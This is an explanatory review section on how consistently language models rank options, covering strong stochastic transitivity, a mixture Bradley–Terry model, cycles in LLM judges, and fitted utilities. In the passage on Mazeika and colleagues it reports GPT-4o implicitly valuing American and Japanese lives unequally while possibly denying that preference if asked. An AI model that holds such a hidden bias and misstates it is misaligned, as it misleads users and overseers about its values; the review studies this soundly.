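Whether averaging is a mistake depends on what we want to know. Averaging over the two orders removes position bias, which can be strong. When Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 chose by label or position at least 95% of the time, on average. We should average over both orders to learn how a model ranks portfolios apart from this bias, but not to predict what it will tell a user, who sees only one order. Averaging over acts of different severity is harder to justify, because a model could reasonably rank a cruel act above a disloyal one in one group and below it in another.

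### One noisy score or several rankings?

Even if a model's preferences rarely form cycles, a single score per option may not explain how *often* the model makes each choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models and four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the pedestrian that a self-driving car should hit. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders with four versions of the prompt, and drew several answers each time.

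They began with strong stochastic transitivity, which holds whenever each option has one score and the noise is independent and has the same spread for every option. For three options ranked i, j, k by their overall share of wins, they measured the shortfall

$$\max\bigl(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\ 0\bigr)$$

and averaged it over all triples. For the inmates' choices between rectangles, for example, the shortfall was 18 percentage points (85% minus 67%).

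To estimate how much of the shortfall could occur by chance, the researchers found the best-fitting rule in which an option's chance of winning depends only on its lead in overall wins and never falls as the lead grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this rule. For nearly every model and task, the observed shortfall was too large to be explained by chance under this rule.

The excess also remained when each prompt and order was analyzed separately, so pooling doesn't explain it. It was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, but 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. With thousands of answers, even a tiny excess can be statistically significant.

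Some of these violations are cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Choices can also violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle, and the inmates' choices contained no cycles.

For the same reason, this result doesn't contradict what Mazeika and colleagues found. They fitted Thurstone's model and checked whether it predicted the more frequent choice in each pair, which it did more accurately for larger models. That tests the direction of preferences, whereas the shortfall measures their strength. Chawla and colleagues' test rules out only the simple form of Thurstone's model, in which every option has the same spread, although they say it rules out Thurstone's model. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome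 its own spread, and that version can violate strong stochastic transitivity. It can't produce a cycle like GPT-OSS's, but we can't tell from the average shortfall how many violations are cycles.

### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws one of them each time it answers. In their *mixture Bradley–Terry model*, the probability of choosing x over y is

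$$p_{xy} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{xk}-s_{yk})}}\right].$$

The model uses component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Each component has its own score $s_{xk}$ for every option $x$, and a probability $\alpha_k$ of tossing a fair coin instead. The researchers added the coin toss because language models sometimes refuse to choose or say they are picking at random.

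Two components are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose that 40% of the time a model always ranks x above y and y above z. The other 60% of the time it leans the opposite way, choosing z over y and y over x 75% of the time each, and therefore z over x 90% of the time. Overall, it chooses

- x over y with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%,
- y over z with probability 55%,
- z over x with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

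The second component has more weight, so it determines the preference between x and z. Its preferences between neighbouring options are less certain, so the first component determines those.

The researchers allowed up to five components and reported the effective number of components, which is 1 when a single component has all the weight and 1.96 when two components have weights of 40% and 60%. An asterisk in the table marks fits where the algorithm did not converge properly.

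| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

A mixture with more components always fits the existing data at least as well, so the researchers also tested predictions. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as single-score models did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

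For moral dilemmas, the same method finds components in human answers that look something like different value systems. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and other high-status people, and a third is smaller. We would expect several rankings because these answers come from many different people. Gemma 4 has a single component, which resembles the largest human one.

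The factual tasks show that a mixture's components needn't represent values. Denver is the 19th largest American city by population. Two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third out of the 50 cities, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The mixture compactly describes the model's inconsistent answers about Denver, not two ways of valuing its population.

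The mixture should be treated with caution because it doesn't capture whatever causes some of the violations of strong stochastic transitivity. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit uses only one component, which always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but the choices still violate it. For example, OLMo 3 has one component for half-lives and an excess shortfall of 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study.

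The components come from answers pooled over prompts and orders. If a model follows one ranking when it sees a role-play instruction and another when it doesn't, the fit may have two components even though the model never picks a ranking at random. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise, which is Thurstone's explanation for why similar options are easy to compare. In simulations where the mixture model was correct, they recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, which is close to the number they report for DeepSeek-R1 on moral dilemmas and OLMo 3 on cities.

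The results on moral principles are a further problem. Bradley–Terry choices and coin tosses are both mixtures of orderings, so every mixture Bradley–Terry model is one too. Such a model therefore can't exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets that failed Wasson and colleagues' mixture test. It could still be a good approximation, and the two studies used different models and questions. But Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to pooled answers, which may have improved the fit, since Wasson and colleagues showed that averaging makes a mixture fit better. The fairest comparison would be to run the mixture test on Chawla and colleagues' data, separately for each prompt and order.

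### Does thinking first help?

Most of these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, used non-reasoning modes because they needed the answer to be the first token. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate before answering, and they leave open whether deliberation would make choices more transitive.

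The study of several rankings offers some evidence on whether reasoning makes choices more consistent, because some of its models write out their reasoning before they choose. On the moral dilemmas, the excess shortfall was 7.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 9.2 for OLMo 3, which both reason first, and 8.6 for Gemma 3, which answers directly. GPT-OSS also reasons first, but its excess shortfall was only 2.6 points. Reasoning doesn't remove the inconsistencies, but we can't isolate its effect from these results because the models differ in many other ways. To measure that effect, we would have to test the same model with and without reasoning.

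### Language models as judges

Cycles matter in practice when a language model judges other models' answers. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval use these judgments to rank chatbots by their win rate against one fixed baseline. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yi Xu and colleagues, which found that the judges' preferences are not transitive and that the ranking can depend on the baseline.

Suppose a judge prefers chatbot A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time.

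| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Any of the three can come first, depending on the baseline. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would make all three tie, as in any symmetric cycle. A tie is fairer than an arbitrary winner. Later work on judges has proposed several ways to recover stable rankings.

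Chawla and colleagues object that this work treats cycles as a fault to correct, when they may show that the judge applies several standards. If a judge sometimes rewards accuracy and sometimes style, for example, separate rankings for the two would be more useful than one stable compromise. Cycles that come from position bias or factual confusion are not worth preserving. We can't tell from the cycles alone which explanation is correct.

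### From pairwise choices to behaviour

A utility function that predicts a model's answers to forced choices may not predict what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They compared each reply with the utilities they had fitted to the model's pairwise choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That suggests the fitted utilities capture something beyond the forced choices, though they failed to predict up to two fifths of the replies. The replies were also only statements about what the model would do, not actions with consequences.

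They also tested whether the sizes of the utilities mean anything, by including lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the fitted numbers were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, each lottery's utility would equal the expected utility of its outcomes. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. This is better evidence that differences between utilities are meaningful than a low rate of cycles, which is only evidence that the options can be put in order.

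Their most striking claims need more than order, too. From GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives in different countries, they inferred that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, even though the model might deny such a preference if asked outright. The method fits a curve of the form

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then finds the numbers at which two countries' utilities are equal. Because the curve is logarithmic, small errors in utility become large errors in the exchange rate. An error half as large as the utility gained from saving ten times as many lives would change the rate by a factor of about three.

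The exchange rate also depends on where the model is indifferent, which is where presentation matters most. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, and that this instability affects its choices only near indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the option labels or placed them after long passages about software. These checks make it less likely that the overall ranking is an accident of wording. But a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes doesn't guarantee that any particular exchange rate is accurate.

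Real decisions also tend to have more than two options. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which shouldn't affect the choice between those two. On their index, where 1 means no effect, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. A score of 0.12 means the odds between the original two changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 94–6. A model can therefore be almost perfectly transitive when it compares pairs and still choose differently when there are more options.

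Training can change the preferences that these tests measure. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, one of them close to zero, and its choices between portfolios then closely matched the targets. An investor could train a model to match her own risk aversion in the same way. To know whether this carried over to managing her money, she would have to test the model on that task, with more than two options and without restricting its answers to a single token.

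Transitive choices also needn't reflect values. A model that always picked the longer description would never form a cycle, and word count would serve as its utility function. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for saying that a model weighs moral values. They cite earlier work in which models' self-reported values did not predict their later judgments.
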